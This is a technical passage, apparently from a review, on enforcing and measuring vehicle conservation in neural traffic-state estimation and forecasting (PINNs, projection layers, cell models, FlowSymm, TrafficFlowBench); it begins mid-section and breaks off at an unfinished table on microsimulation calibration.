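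On the same recordings, networks that learned the diagram were generally more accurate than both networks with a fixed diagram and interpolation and smoothing methods. The detectors in this test supplied speed as well as density, so the data determined the height of the curve this time. Where dense traffic was rare in the data, the learned curve bent upward, implying that flow rises again as traffic nears a standstill. Shi and colleagues corrected this by adding another penalty, on upward curvature.

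ARZ beat LWR with fixed diagrams, but LWR did better when the diagrams were learned. Shi and colleagues think this is because the ARZ equations are harder to train with, so a more realistic model does not necessarily give a better estimate.

A single speed-density curve, learned or not, allows only one speed at each density, but measured speeds vary widely in congestion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-data fusion oriented traffic state estimation*, replace it with fifteen curves, each fitted to a different percentile of speed. They obtain an estimate from each curve and use the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty.

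### Choosing the weights

Detectors miscount and traffic strays from the fundamental diagram, so a network trained on real data cannot match every reading and also bring the residual to zero everywhere. Training ends in a compromise that depends on the loss weights. Without this conflict, the same estimate would minimise the loss whatever the weights were.

Suppose two detectors on a road in a steady state count 1,500 and 1,470 vehicles per hour, because the second misses 2%. The true flows are equal. Fitting two flows a and b means minimising

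α[(a − 1,500)² + (b − 1,470)²] + β(a − b)²,

and the best fit leaves a difference of

a − b = 30α / (α + 2β).

When α and β are equal, 10 vehicles an hour still disappear between the detectors. Making β ten times as large as α reduces this to 1.4. A penalty reduces violations of conservation, but no finite weight eliminates them. A very large β is also a problem, because the readings then count for too little and an empty road satisfies the equation perfectly.

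The right ratio also depends on units. The residual of 300 vehicles per kilometre per hour in the earlier example contributes 90,000 to the loss, while a density error of 5 vehicles per kilometre contributes 25. Measured per minute, the same residual is 5 and also contributes 25. Researchers therefore rescale the residual, but they still have to choose the weights. Shi and colleagues found that the best ratio of β to α fell as they added detectors, which makes sense because the readings then determine more of the estimate.

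The usual remedy is to train many networks with different loss weights, keep the best, and repeat this for each road. Lazareva and Tarakanov avoid this search with loss-conditioning, which feeds the weights to the network as inputs alongside x and t. At each training step, they draw four random sets of weights and use each set both as an input and in the loss. One network thus learns estimates for a range of weights. After training, they query it at the centre of that range.

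On NGSIM, with 30% of the sensors hidden, the loss-conditioned network had an error of 0.262 at those sensors. Ordinary PINNs trained with 20 random sets of weights had a best error of 0.267 and a median of 0.380, and this search took about five times as much computation. But an ordinary PINN reached 0.229 with weights that Lazareva and Tarakanov had found by querying the loss-conditioned network at different settings. So the random search had missed better weights, and on that road the loss-conditioned network was more useful for finding weights than as the final estimator.

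### Why shocks are hard to learn

The derivatives in the residual do not exist at a shock, so a smooth network can only approximate the jump in density with a steep slope, which the loss penalizes.

In the shock from the first section, density rises from 15 to 60 vehicles per kilometre and the front moves upstream at 6.7 km/h. If the network moves the front at the right speed but spreads the rise evenly over 100 metres, the residual is 48,000 vehicles per kilometre per hour on the first ninth of the slope, where traffic is still free, and −6,000 on the rest. These cancel exactly over the whole slope, so the network has created no vehicles overall, but their squares do not cancel. The penalty grows as the slope narrows towards the true shock. Halving the width to 50 metres doubles every residual and quadruples every square over half the length, so the total penalty doubles.

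The steep part is also thin, so collocation points spread evenly over the road may miss it. The network can then predict a front in the wrong place with almost no increase in the physics loss.

Huang and Agarwal (2023), in *On the Limitations of Physics-Informed Deep Learning*, measured how much harder shocks make training. They simulated traffic on a ring road with LWR, and again with LWR plus a small viscosity term, ε ∂²k/∂x², which smooths the shocks. They then trained a PINN on each simulation, using the matching equation and 10% of the densities at the start time and at the ends of the road. The relative error was 0.309 without viscosity and 0.016 with it. Using 90% of those densities only reduced the error without viscosity to 0.285.

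Blurred fronts cannot explain most of that error. The two simulations differed by a relative mean squared value of 0.35%, and taking the square root to match the scale of the other errors gives about 6%. The successful estimate of the rounded traffic would therefore also have been within about 8% of the sharp version. The network trained without viscosity did not find an estimate even that close, which fits Huang and Agarwal's explanation that shocks make training unstable.

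The remedy worked much less well on real traffic. For the NGSIM recording of US-101, the PINNs were trained on every density at the start time and at both ends of the road. Adding viscosity reduced the error only from 0.345 to 0.319, and other values of ε gave 0.310 at best. A standard numerical method for solving LWR, given the same data, had an error of 0.231 and reproduced the stop-and-go waves that both PINNs smoothed away.

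### What viscosity changes in the physics

Adding viscosity still conserves vehicles, because it is equivalent to replacing the flow Q(k) with Q(k) − ε ∂k/∂x. Vehicles then slow down where traffic is denser ahead. Huang and Agarwal defend this as realistic, since drivers brake gradually when they see a queue.

The added diffusion term, scaled by ε, changes where and how fast traffic moves. In the ring-road tests by Shi and colleagues, ε was 0.005 on a ring scaled to a length of one, which spreads a jump of half the jam density over about 4% of the ring. In a nearly stationary queue that gets denser along the road, Q(k) is close to zero and the diffusion term can make the flow negative, meaning that vehicles reverse. A disturbance also affects the whole road at once, although the effect far away is tiny, so the limits on wave speed no longer hold exactly. A larger ε makes training easier but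 worsens these side effects.

### Splitting the road between networks

*Adaptive Domain Decomposition Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Traffic State Estimation* (Ka, Leclercq and Ukkusuri, 2026) divides the road into parts and leaves the equation unchanged. The method, ADD-PINN, first trains one network on the whole road for a quarter of the training time. It then averages the squared residual over time at each position. Peaks in this profile mark places where the network fits poorly, usually because shocks occur there. The method cuts the road at a low point of the profile to avoid splitting a peak, and gives each part its own network, which starts from the first network's estimate.

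The test used camera recordings of 4.2 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville on five mornings in 2022, with three to seven cells serving as detectors. Ka and colleagues trained six methods ten times on each combination of day and detector count, for 1,500 runs. The table gives average relative errors in speed.

| Method | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a traffic equation | 34.71% | 39 s |
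| Plain PINN | 17.73% | 538 s |
| PINN with extra points where the residual is large | 16.90% | 115 s |
| PINN with viscosity | 16.81% | 249 s |
| Four networks on fixed blocks of space and time | 16.87% | 1,189 s |
| ADD-PINN | 16.26% | 496 s |

Splitting the road helped only a little. Viscosity alone achieved more than half of ADD-PINN's improvement over a plain PINN, in half the training time. ADD-PINN's advantage was largest with three detectors, where it reduced the error from 21.0% to 18.8%. With seven detectors, the four fixed blocks did better on average. Adding the traffic equation made a far larger difference than any refinement of it, even though Ka and colleagues used the Greenshields diagram and gave the equation a weight of only 0.05, against 0.85 for the data.

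Splitting the network can also increase error. On a short stretch of Interstate 80 with diffuse congestion, an automatic check for sharp changes in speed never split the network in 50 runs, and the average error was 15.25%. Forcing a split raised the error to 16.36%.

The cut creates a new place where the model can lose vehicles. When the densities on its two sides differ enough, ADD-PINN applies the earlier shock-speed condition and learns the speed during training. That condition is right for a boundary that moves with the shock, but the cut is fixed, so conservation requires equal flows on both sides. If 1,500 vehicles per hour arrive and 1,200 leave, as in the earlier shock, a learned speed of −6.7 km/h satisfies the condition even though 300 vehicles per hour disappear at the cut. Ka and colleagues describe these terms as discouraging such imbalances, but do not claim exact conservation.

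### Ramps

Without a term for ramps, the residual penalises correct estimates near them. At the on-ramp in the first section's example, the true density has a residual of 2,000 vehicles per kilometre per hour, so training pushes the estimate toward what traffic would be if no vehicles entered there. Including the conservation law's terms for entering and leaving vehicles in the residual fixes this.

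Including ramp terms in the equation requires ramp counts, and many ramps have no working detector. A network could learn the missing flows during training, but it could then hide any violation near a ramp by adjusting its estimate of how many vehicles enter or leave. Neither Ka and colleagues nor Lazareva and Tarakanov include ramp terms. The US-101 recording used by Huang and Agarwal and by Shi and colleagues has an on-ramp and an off-ramp within its 600-odd metres, so some of the error in those experiments may come from an equation that was wrong for the road.

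### Estimating traffic as it happens

All the experiments so far reconstruct past traffic. Real-time estimation requires training to finish before the estimate is out of date. *Online Traffic Density Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wilkman, Morozovska and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from probe vehicles that measure the speed and density around them.

Wilkman and colleagues' method keeps only the last three minutes of data and trains a new network about every 18 seconds. Each network has to cover the time until the next one is ready, so its collocation points extend 36 seconds past the last reading. Each network starts from the previous one's parameters, shifted in time, which saves most of the training. Wilkman and colleagues first state the problem as fitting the data under a hard constraint that the residual is exactly zero. This is computationally intractable,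 so they replace the constraint with a penalty whose weights grow during training as long as the residual persists.

Wilkman and colleagues compared the PINN with an observer, a traffic model driven by the probe data, in a simulation. The simulated free speed dropped from 37.5 to 18.75 km/h after ten minutes and later rose to 30 km/h, while the observer's free speed stayed at 37.5 km/h. The observer was more accurate while its free speed was right. After the drop, the PINN learned the new speed and became more accurate. Once the speed rose again, the two ended up about equally accurate.

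Training for more than about 300 passes through the data raised the error, because the readings were older by the time the estimate was ready. When the delay was artificially held constant, the error kept falling with more training.

In a more realistic simulation of individual vehicles, a band of false density formed on a stretch with no probe vehicle. The traffic equation propagated the error along the road, as it would a correct density, until a probe arrived and new readings removed it.

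GenCast, presented at AAAI 2026, uses the same kind of penalty to forecast traffic in regions without sensors. The equation can limit how traffic there changes over time, but it cannot determine the amount of traffic, because any constant density, including zero, satisfies it exactly. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as roads with sensors.

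## Building conservation into the model's output or structure

A hard constraint prevents a network from breaking conservation by limiting what it can output, whereas a penalty in the training loss only discourages it. The simplest way to impose a hard constraint is to correct each forecast after the network produces it. Other models predict how vehicles move and calculate the traffic from those movements. Still others start from balanced flows and allow only changes that keep them balanced.

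### Projecting a forecast onto balanced flows

Suppose a neural network predicts that in the next hour 1,000 vehicles will reach a junction on the main road and 200 on a ramp, and that 1,260 will leave, 60 more than arrive. A projection layer, placed after the network's last ordinary layer, replaces these numbers with the closest ones for which arrivals equal departures.

Write the predictions as y = (1,000, 200, 1,260) and the layout of the junction as A = (1, 1, −1), with 1 for a road that enters and −1 for a road that leaves. Then Ay is inflow minus outflow, here −60, and b is the value it should have. The flows that satisfy Ay = b with the smallest total squared change are

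y* = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

With b = 0 and AAᵀ = 3, the formula divides the 60 vehicles equally among the three roads. It adds 20 to each inflow and takes 20 from the outflow, which gives 1,020, 220 and 1,240. For a larger network, A has one row per junction, and the formula balances all the junctions at once. The rows must be linearly independent, because otherwise AAᵀ has no inverse.

The equal split ignores the size of each flow, so the ramp changes by 10% and the outgoing road by only 1.6%. It can also produce a negative flow. If the predictions are 1,000, 10 and 950, projection gives 980, −10 and 970, which balance but are impossible. Preventing this requires a constraint that keeps every flow at or above zero.

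The number b is how many more vehicles enter during the interval than leave, which is the increase in vehicles between the detectors. If a queue there grows by 30 vehicles during the hour, b is 30 and projection gives 1,030, 230 and 1,230. Setting b to zero is reasonable for daily totals, or for free-flowing traffic that crosses the junction in much less than the interval, but it is wrong while a queue grows or clears. On the nearly full kilometre described earlier, 130 vehicles entered in five minutes and 110 left. With b = 0, the layer would change a perfect forecast of those counts to 120 entering and 120 leaving. A forecaster must also predict or assume b, because the interval has not happened yet.

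### A projection layer on Sacramento's freeways

Attari and colleagues added such a layer to a graph network that forecasts hourly flow at 318 detector stations around Sacramento. The road layout gave them 312 possible balance equations, but they kept only 62. They dropped the others because of missing readings or because the measured flows were too far from balancing (by more than 10% on average, or too often by more than 30%). Each remaining equation compares one station with the next. They set b to each pair's average imbalance over the training period, to allow for ramps without counters.

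The layer reduced the average violation from 122 vehicles per hour to about 0.0001, while the average forecast error fell only from 267 to 264 vehicles per hour. But the violation measures distance from Ay = b, and b is a single average for day and night. If an uncounted ramp carries 600 vehicles per hour at rush hour and 50 at night, real traffic does not satisfy the equation at either time, so a forecast can satisfy it better than the true flows do.

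The layer also affects training, which adjusts the network along the gradient of the loss. Any part of the gradient that would change the balance has no effect, because the layer undoes the change. In Sacramento, an average of 92.3% of the gradient remained, measured by its squared size. If the loss is squared error, the other 7.7% is the share of the error that arises because the real flows do not satisfy Ay = b, and training cannot reduce it. This share was largest at night, at 10.9%, which Attari and colleagues attribute to low and variable traffic. Another possible reason is that a b averaged over the whole day fits night traffic badly.

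Attari and colleagues mainly wanted to trace which training data influence the forecasts. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained network would change if one training sample counted slightly more. They include the projection layer in this calculation, so a sample can affect a station through the balance equations as well as through the network's weights. They then score each station by how strongly its forecast responds to the parameter changes that matter most in the test period.

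The scores were highest around the downtown interchange and close to zero more than about 50 km away. Of the 30 highest-scoring stations, 26 were also among the 30 busiest. Accounting for the constraints left the top two stations in place but reordered most of the others.

To test the scores, Attari and colleagues retrained the networks with the inputs from the ten highest-scoring stations hidden. The average error across all stations rose to 384 vehicles per hour without the layer and 390 with it. Hiding the ten lowest-scoring stations instead gave errors of 264 and 265. The balance equations therefore did not make up for the missing data. Some of the increase may have occurred because the test restored inputs that the networks had not learned to use.

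### Moving vehicles from cell to cell

A model can also conserve vehicles by predicting their movements and calculating the counts from them. With the road divided into cells, the model predicts how many vehicles cross each border in each time step. The conservation law then gives the new number of vehicles in every cell.

Suppose three cells hold 20, 30 and 25 vehicles. Ten enter the first cell, 8 and 12 cross the inner borders, and 9 leave the last cell. The cells then hold 22, 26 and 28, and the total rises from 75 to 76. If the network had predicted 11 crossings at the first inner border instead of 8, the first two cells would hold 19 and 29. Both counts would be wrong, but the total would still be 76, because every vehicle that leaves one cell arrives in the next. The calculation uses no derivatives, so shocks do not cause the difficulty they cause for a PINN.

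An early forecaster of this kind comes from Pereira, Lang and Kulcsár (2021), in *Short-Term Traffic Prediction Using Physics-Aware Neural Networks*. In their model, the number of vehicles that cross a border in one step is

C × N × (share of the upstream cell that is occupied) × (share of the downstream cell that is free),

where N is the number of vehicles in a jammed cell. The network supplies the rate C, which must lie between 0 and ½. At most half of a cell's vehicles can then leave in one step, and at most half of its free space can fill, so no cell ends up with a negative number of vehicles or more than it can hold.

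Pereira and colleagues tested the model on 8.2 km of the Dutch A12 motorway, divided into 150-metre cells. One recurrent network estimates the rates from the last 15 minutes of counts at 15 detectors, and a second predicts them for the next ten minutes. The average error for predictions ten minutes ahead was 14.2% at those detectors and 14.0% at two detectors they had left out of training. The two extra detectors were not a hard test, however, because each was only 300 metres from one used in training.

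The A12 section also has an exit and an entrance without counts. The model leaves both out, so vehicles that take the exit stay on the road in the model. Because the training loss measures only flow errors, and the model estimates new starting densities for each 25-minute window, these vehicles can appear as extra density between detectors. The model could then forecast flows well and conserve vehicles exactly while getting densities wrong. Errors were slightly higher in the middle of the section, where the ramps are. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the traffic model constraining flows most there, but the missing ramps may have contributed.

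More recent methods learn the whole rule for flows across cell borders. *(U)NFV* (2025) replaces the usual formula with a neural network but keeps the cell-by-cell accounting, and it can train on highway measurements that do not strictly obey conservation. *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Network Solver for First Order Hyperbolic Nonlinear PDEs* (2026) uses the same approach to predict traffic recorded by drones.

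### Neural cellular automata

In a traffic cellular automaton, each cell is either empty or holds one vehicle with a whole-number speed, and every vehicle follows the same local rules. Bragone and Barreau (2026), in *Learning Traffic Flow Dynamics with Stochastic Physics-Informed Neural Cellular Automata*, trained networks to learn these rules from simulated traffic on a single-lane ring road. Their plain version predicts the next contents of every cell. In one test, it created an extra vehicle at the second step, and the error spread. Their physics-informed version predicts each vehicle's speed and then moves the vehicle that many cells forward.

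Both versions learned a simple set of rules well, but their results differed clearly on the harder KKW-1 rules, in which drivers also adapt to the speed of the vehicle ahead. The table gives the average error in cell values and the average number of vehicles wrongly added or lost. Training used 100 cells and 10, 15 or 20 vehicles.

| KKW-1 test | Cell error, plain | Cell error, physics-informed | Vehicle error, plain | Vehicle error, physics-informed |
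|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells (as in training) | 0.128 | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.0000 |
| 50 cells | 0.407 | 0.042 | 0.714 | 0.0005 |
| 150 cells | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.0000 |
| 8 vehicles | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.0010 |
| 12 vehicles | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.129 | 0.0000 |
| 17 vehicles | 0.320 | 0.028 | 0.590 | 0.0000 |

The plain version did better on the unfamiliar 150-cell road than on the length it was trained on, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its errors. Crowding seems to matter more, since both versions had their largest errors on the shortest of the three roads, where the same number of vehicles is twice as dense as on 100 cells. Cell errors also generally rose with the number of vehicles.

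The physics-informed version's vehicle error is not always zero. Bragone and Barreau say conservation depends on correct speeds. If the network sends two vehicles to the same cell, the cell can record only one.

Another version predicts a probability for each possible speed and draws one at random according to those probabilities, which avoids the blurred averages described earlier. It still moves whole vehicles, so it also conserves the number of vehicles.

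These tests made conservation easier to enforce because a ring road has no ramps or ends and the model starts with the exact position of every vehicle. On a real road, the vehicle total can be only as accurate as the counts at the entrances and exits.

### Allowing only balanced corrections

*FLOWSYMM* (Demirci, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) estimates average daily flows on the roads of Los Angeles County, where counters cover only 38% of the 7,498 road segments. The method first fills in the missing flows with the smallest values that balance every junction. It assumes the number of vehicles that start or end their trips at each junction is known.

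FlowSymm then generates 256 corrections that keep the junctions balanced and leave the flows on counted roads unchanged. For example, if two uncounted routes connect the same two junctions, one such correction moves 50 vehicles from one route to the other. A graph network calculates how much of each correction to apply, using features such as the number of lanes and the speed limit. A final refinement step adjusts the uncounted flows again.

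The table gives the remaining imbalance, called the divergence residual, and the error on roads whose counts the methods were not given. Demirci and colleagues scale the flows so that the largest is 1.

| Method | Divergence residual | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.69 | 0.083 |
| Graph network | 5.71 | 0.066 |
| Minimum divergence, no network | 2.94 | 0.071 |
| Bil-GCN, an earlier network with a balance penalty | 2.83 | 0.062 |
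| FlowSymm | 2.81 | 0.057 |

The paper calls FlowSymm's result "strict physical consistency", but its residual is almost the same as that of the simple minimum-divergence baseline. The residual is the square root of the sum of squared imbalances at 5,749 junctions. If the imbalances were equal in size, a residual of 2.81 would mean an imbalance of 0.037 at each junction, or about 4% of the largest flow in the data.

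The refinement step is the main reason the residual is not zero. Demirci and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that this step deliberately allows a small violation to absorb noise in the counts. The step weighs a balance term against staying close to the flows from the previous step. In the printed formula, however, the target of the balance term is the imbalance of the counted roads alone, rather than c.

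Suppose a counted road brings 1,000 vehicles into a junction and one uncounted road leads out. The earlier steps correctly assign 1,000 vehicles to the uncounted road. The counted road alone gives an imbalance of 1,000, so the balance term at this junction is smallest when the uncounted road is empty. The refinement therefore reduces that road's flow below 1,000, by an amount that depends on a learned weight.

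Some imbalance can exist before the refinement. If every road at a junction has a counter and the counts disagree, changing the flows on uncounted roads cannot balance that junction. This may partly explain why the three methods that use balance have similar residuals.

Demirci and colleagues also tried projecting a network's unconstrained corrections onto the balanced ones. This raised the error to 0.201, from 0.083 for the plain network, which they attribute to a weak training signal. The Sacramento layer caused no such loss of accuracy, perhaps because it fixed only 62 combinations of 318 flows. In Los Angeles, if the road graph is connected, the balanced corrections span at most 1,750 of 7,498 independent directions, so projection discards most of what the network predicts.

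### How one bad input spreads

Imposing a hard constraint assumes that the balance equation is right and that any imbalance comes from the predictions. In the earlier junction example, the predictions were 1,000, 200 and 1,260. Suppose the first two are correct, but the true outgoing flow is 1,200 and the network predicts 1,260 because the outgoing detector overcounts by 5%. Projection reduces the error on the outgoing road from 60 to 40, but makes both correct predictions wrong by 20. The total squared error falls from 3,600 to 2,400, while the total absolute error, the more common measure in forecasting, rises from 60 to 80.

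Now suppose all three predictions are right, and the other 60 vehicles join from a ramp missing from the map. The layer makes the same changes and introduces an error of 20 on every road. As with the earlier flow-balance checks, the imbalance alone is not enough to identify its cause.

The error can also spread beyond one junction. For example, five detectors in a row with no ramps between them might each have a true flow of 1,500. If the model predicts 1,560 at one and the correct flow at the others, projection with b = 0 sets all five to 1,512, however far they are from the one with the error. Methods that keep counted flows fixed shift the whole error to uncounted roads. If the main road and the outgoing road have counters but the ramp does not, the 5% overcount changes the estimated ramp flow from 200 to 260, an error of 30%.

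One option is to weight the projection so that it changes less reliable predictions more. If the typical error on the outgoing road is twice that on the others, its expected squared error is four times as large. Adjusting the predictions in that proportion gives 1,010, 210 and 1,220, which halves the errors left by the equal split. However, this requires knowing which detector is less reliable.

A layer can also allow some slack, for example by accepting any imbalance of up to 30 vehicles and correcting only the excess. The junction's flows then become 1,010, 210 and 1,250. *Harnessing Floating Car Data, Traffic Camera Observations, and Network Flow Analysis* (2026) uses a looser version, a training penalty that applies only when the total number of vehicles in the network changes by more than a set tolerance. This avoids over-constraining individual roads, but local errors can cancel out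 in the total.

Checking the sensors first, as in Sacramento, also helps, but there it left only a fifth of the possible equations. A 2% miscount would also pass a 10% test. Estimating b from past data absorbs a constant miscount or a steady flow from a missing ramp, so the layer no longer spreads it. The forecasts then reproduce the detector's error, and b becomes wrong when someone repairs the detector.

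### Filtering on a traffic model

Kalman filtering, a much older approach, treats both the traffic model and the measurements as uncertain. Moreau and Lelarge, in *Assimilation of Sparse Vehicle Trajectories with a Macroscopic Traffic Model*, use it to estimate speeds from a few connected cars. Their filter first runs an LWR model forward one time step by converting speeds to densities with a fundamental diagram, moving vehicles across cell borders as described above, and converting the new densities back to speeds.

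The filter then compares the predicted speeds with the cars' measurements and corrects them by a fraction of the difference, called the gain. For a single cell,

gain = model variance / (model variance + measurement variance).

Suppose the model predicts 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, and a car reports 40 km/h with a standard deviation of 20. The gain is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, so the corrected speed is 56 km/h. The filter also tracks how errors in different cells vary together, so one measurement can correct the estimates for cells that have no car in them.

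The filter conserves vehicles when it moves them across borders, but not when it corrects its estimate. If it lowers the estimated speed, the fundamental diagram implies a higher density, so the filter adds vehicles that crossed no border. This can help when a detector's 2% miscount builds up a false queue. A strictly conserving model cannot remove that queue, but a filter can if speed data from cars show them driving through it at full speed.

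The filter's results depend on the variances. Moreau and Lelarge found the model's variance hard to set because that variance depends on how wrong the traffic equations are. With 5% of vehicles reporting, a fixed gain of one half was slightly more accurate than the calculated gain on US-101 but much less accurate on Interstate 80.

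## Measuring whether a prediction is physically consistent

Physical consistency has to be measured, because a hard constraint guarantees only that predictions satisfy the equation it enforces, and models without one offer no guarantee. Six tests are available, but they need different data and each can miss serious errors.

| Test | Data needed | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation residual | Flow, density, detector positions, ramp counts | The amount of traffic |
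| Balance at a junction | Flow on every road that meets there, and any change in queues | Flows that are all too high or too low by the same percentage |
| Bounds on density and flow | Density, flow, number of lanes, an estimate of capacity | Any error within the bounds |
| Wave speed against the shock formula | Flow and density on both sides of a front, and its position over time | Where and when the front forms |
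| Recovery of the fundamental diagram | Flow and density in free and congested traffic | Where and when each state occurs |
| Error at held-out sensors | Detectors hidden from the model | Traffic between detectors, and faults in the hidden ones |

Another check is whether predicted flow (q), density (k) and speed (v) satisfy q = kv. This is useful if a model predicts all three separately, but it may test nothing on measured data. *TrafficFlowBench* (2026), an IEEE Big Data Cup competition, found that PeMS data satisfy the identity with a median error of about 0.1%, because the density values are flow divided by speed. It therefore treats the three quantities as two measurements.

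Wave speeds are hard to measure with five-minute readings. A wave moving upstream at 16 km/h takes three minutes to travel between detectors 0.8 km apart, so it can appear at both in the same reading. Over 8 km it takes 30 minutes, and a timing error of up to five minutes gives a measured speed between 13.7 and 19.2 km/h. The expected speed should be calculated from the flows and densities on either side of the front. IEEE Big Data Cup gives 12 to 20 km/h as typical for a queue growing upstream, but the tail of the queue in the first section's example moves at only 6.7 km/h and satisfies the shock formula exactly.

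Recovering the fundamental diagram requires detectors that record congestion, because the others reveal only the free-flow branch. *Caltrans PEMS highway sensor average flows by occupancy* gives the average flow at each occupancy, including in congestion, so users don't have to process several hundred gigabytes of raw readings. But a model can reproduce the diagram and still predict traffic incorrectly, because shuffling the hours of a correct forecast would leave every point on the same curve.

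Held-out detectors test accuracy directly, but only at their own locations. The test is also easy if each held-out detector is close to one the model uses, as on the Dutch A12. Cameras can observe the road between detectors. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 276 cameras that continuously cover about 4.2 miles of freeway near Nashville. Few roads have such a system, but where one exists, its vehicle tracks give the density anywhere on the road.

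### Benchmarks that record only speed

Nobody can check conservation directly on METR-LA or PEMS-BAY, because they record only speeds.

A fundamental diagram can be used to infer the missing density from speed only in congestion. On the triangular diagram used earlier, a speed of 20 km/h corresponds to 60 vehicles per kilometre. But traffic moves at 100 km/h at every density up to 20 vehicles per kilometre, so a correct speed forecast for a free-flowing lane fits both an almost empty lane and one at capacity. Even in congestion, the inferred density depends on the assumed diagram.

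With speed data alone, one can still measure how fast the edge of a congested area moves and check whether its direction is plausible. The shock formula cannot give an expected speed for that edge without flow and density, so the measured speed has to be compared with the speeds of congestion edges observed on similar roads.

### TrafficFlowBench

TrafficFlowBench was designed to score physical consistency as well as accuracy. The June 2026 draft of its rules describes data from 150 detectors on the main lanes of five Los Angeles freeways, in both directions. They record speed, flow and occupancy every five minutes for all of 2025, or about 11.3 million observations. That is 75,166 per detector, almost exactly the number of five-minute intervals in 261 days. Since 2025 had 261 weekdays, the data probably leave out weekends. (Elsewhere, the draft gives the year as 2018.)

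Under the draft rules, the organisers hide 30%, 50% or 70% of the sensors, and teams reconstruct the missing readings. Teams also forecast traffic at the visible sensors 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. The traffic-state score has four parts:

- 35% for reconstruction
- 30% for forecasting
- 20% for recovering the fundamental diagram
- 15% for the conservation residual

The traffic-state score makes up 30% of the full competition score, so the residual counts for only 4.5% of the total. The draft also has an open division for teams without a transport background. This division scores only the average errors in speed and flow, so a model could win it even if its predictions create or lose vehicles.

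A more informative rule requires finalists to report how accuracy and the residual change when they remove the physics term, and how accuracy changes when sensors cannot exchange information. These comparisons do not affect the ranking, but they would show what the physics contributes on shared data.

The organisers have since changed the competition. According to IEEE Big Data, the data are now synthetic records for ten freeway corridors, generated by a traffic-flow model calibrated on real detector data. The four tasks are to reconstruct missing speeds and flows, predict queues over the next 30 minutes, check conservation and the fundamental diagram, and estimate travel demand. The June weights may no longer apply, and the current scoring rules are on Kaggle. Submissions closed on 6 November 2026, and the results are due at a conference in Phoenix on 14–17 December.

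Conservation is easier to test with synthetic data, because the organisers can know every ramp flow and leave out miscounts. But a model can score well by imitating the simulator, even where the simulator differs from real traffic.

### How a residual score can mislead

The June draft defines the residual score as the average size of ∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x, calculated from differences between neighbouring places and times. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15 vehicles per kilometre and 1,500 vehicles per hour in every lane, everywhere and all day, has a residual of zero, stays within the bounds and lies on the triangular diagram. Its lack of a rush hour would show up only in a comparison with real traffic.

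The actual detector readings would have a larger residual. On a four-lane road carrying 6,000 vehicles per hour, a detector that misses 2% of them records 120 too few per hour. If the next detector is 0.8 km away and counts every vehicle, the measured data have a residual of 120/0.8 = 150 vehicles per kilometre per hour.

Even perfect detectors give a nonzero residual when a queue's tail lies between them, so a model that smoothed the queue away would score better. In the first section's example, the flow is 1,500 vehicles per hour at the upstream detector and 1,200 at the downstream one. The density at each detector stays constant until the tail reaches it, so the residual is −300/0.8 = −375 vehicles per kilometre per hour. Vehicles are accumulating between the detectors, where the calculation has no density reading.

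Averaging over longer periods can hide violations. Suppose a model adds 20 vehicles to a 0.8 km stretch in one five-minute interval and removes them in the next, although none entered or left. The residual is 300 vehicles per kilometre per hour in the first interval and −300 in the second, so its average size is 300. Over a single ten-minute interval, the residual is zero. Scores computed at different time resolutions are therefore not comparable.

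Unrecorded ramps make a correct prediction look wrong. If 600 vehicles per hour join between two detectors 0.8 km apart, a perfect forecast has a residual of 750 vehicles per kilometre per hour for as long as the ramp flow lasts, while a forecast that leaves these vehicles out has a residual of zero. The formula in the June draft has no ramp term, and with an average of only 15 detectors per freeway and direction, most neighbouring pairs probably have ramps between them.

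A low residual is good evidence only if the prediction is also accurate. It is useful to compare a model's residual with that of the measured readings, calculated in the same way. If the model's is much lower, the model may have corrected detector errors, but it may also have smoothed away queues or ignored ramps. Accuracy at held-out sensors can help distinguish these cases. A total residual can also hide where the errors are, as with FlowSymm's single residual for 5,749 junctions.

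### A proposal to certify models against the conservation law

In *Science based AI model certification for new operational environments with application* (2024), Mupupuni, Guntu and colleagues proposed using a physics score to decide whether a trained model could be reused on a different road without collecting much new data there. Their score, the normalized physics loss, measures how far a model's estimates depart from a simulation of the conservation law. A model with a score of up to 2 can be reused, one between 2 and 5 needs refinement, and one above 5 should be discarded.

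In one experiment, a neural network was trained on 6% of the densities from a simulated kilometre of road over 50 seconds. The simulation solved the LWR model with the Greenshields diagram and a free speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The network was then scored against simulations with other free speeds.

| Free speed (m/s) | Normalized physics loss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 1.9 |
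| 20 | 1.0 |
| 25 (as in training) | 0.8 |
| 30 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 6.0 |
| 45 | 9.4 |

The network qualified for reuse at free speeds from 15 to 30 metres per second. But the test mainly detects a wrong fundamental diagram, despite the emphasis on conservation. A density estimate that is correct for a free speed of 25 metres per second conserves vehicles on any road, provided the flows come from the same diagram. The same estimate fails the test at 45 metres per second because the equation then has vehicles moving faster.

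The scores may also carry little information about the network. In the Greenshields diagram, flow is proportional to free speed, so if the density estimate is fixed and only the free speed in the equation changes, the average squared residual follows a parabola. The nine scores fit a parabola to within 0.2, as one would expect if the same density estimate were tested against nine equations. If so, the certificate mostly measures how far the new free speed is from 25.

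All the "true" traffic came from the simulation, and Mupupuni and colleagues say that future work should use real data. On a real road, the test would require a reliable fundamental diagram for the new site, and a high score could mean that the diagram was wrong. The researchers also do not relate the limits of 2 and 5 to a density error that an operator could accept.

### Matching detectors with a model that conserves vehicles

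A model that conserves vehicles and matches the detectors can still get the traffic wrong. Evidence comes from microsimulation, which simulates individual vehicles using rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes. Researchers calibrate these simulations by adjusting parameters until the output resembles measured traffic, but several combinations of parameters can give similar results. For example, overly aggressive driving can partly compensate for an error in how many vehicles enter the road.

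*The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) compared four calibration methods with the simulator's default settings. The small test simulated eight minutes of traffic, with 400 vehicles, on a 1.3 km road with an on-ramp. The table gives the root mean square error in detector counts and the average percentage error in speed across the road.

| Method | Count error | Speed error |
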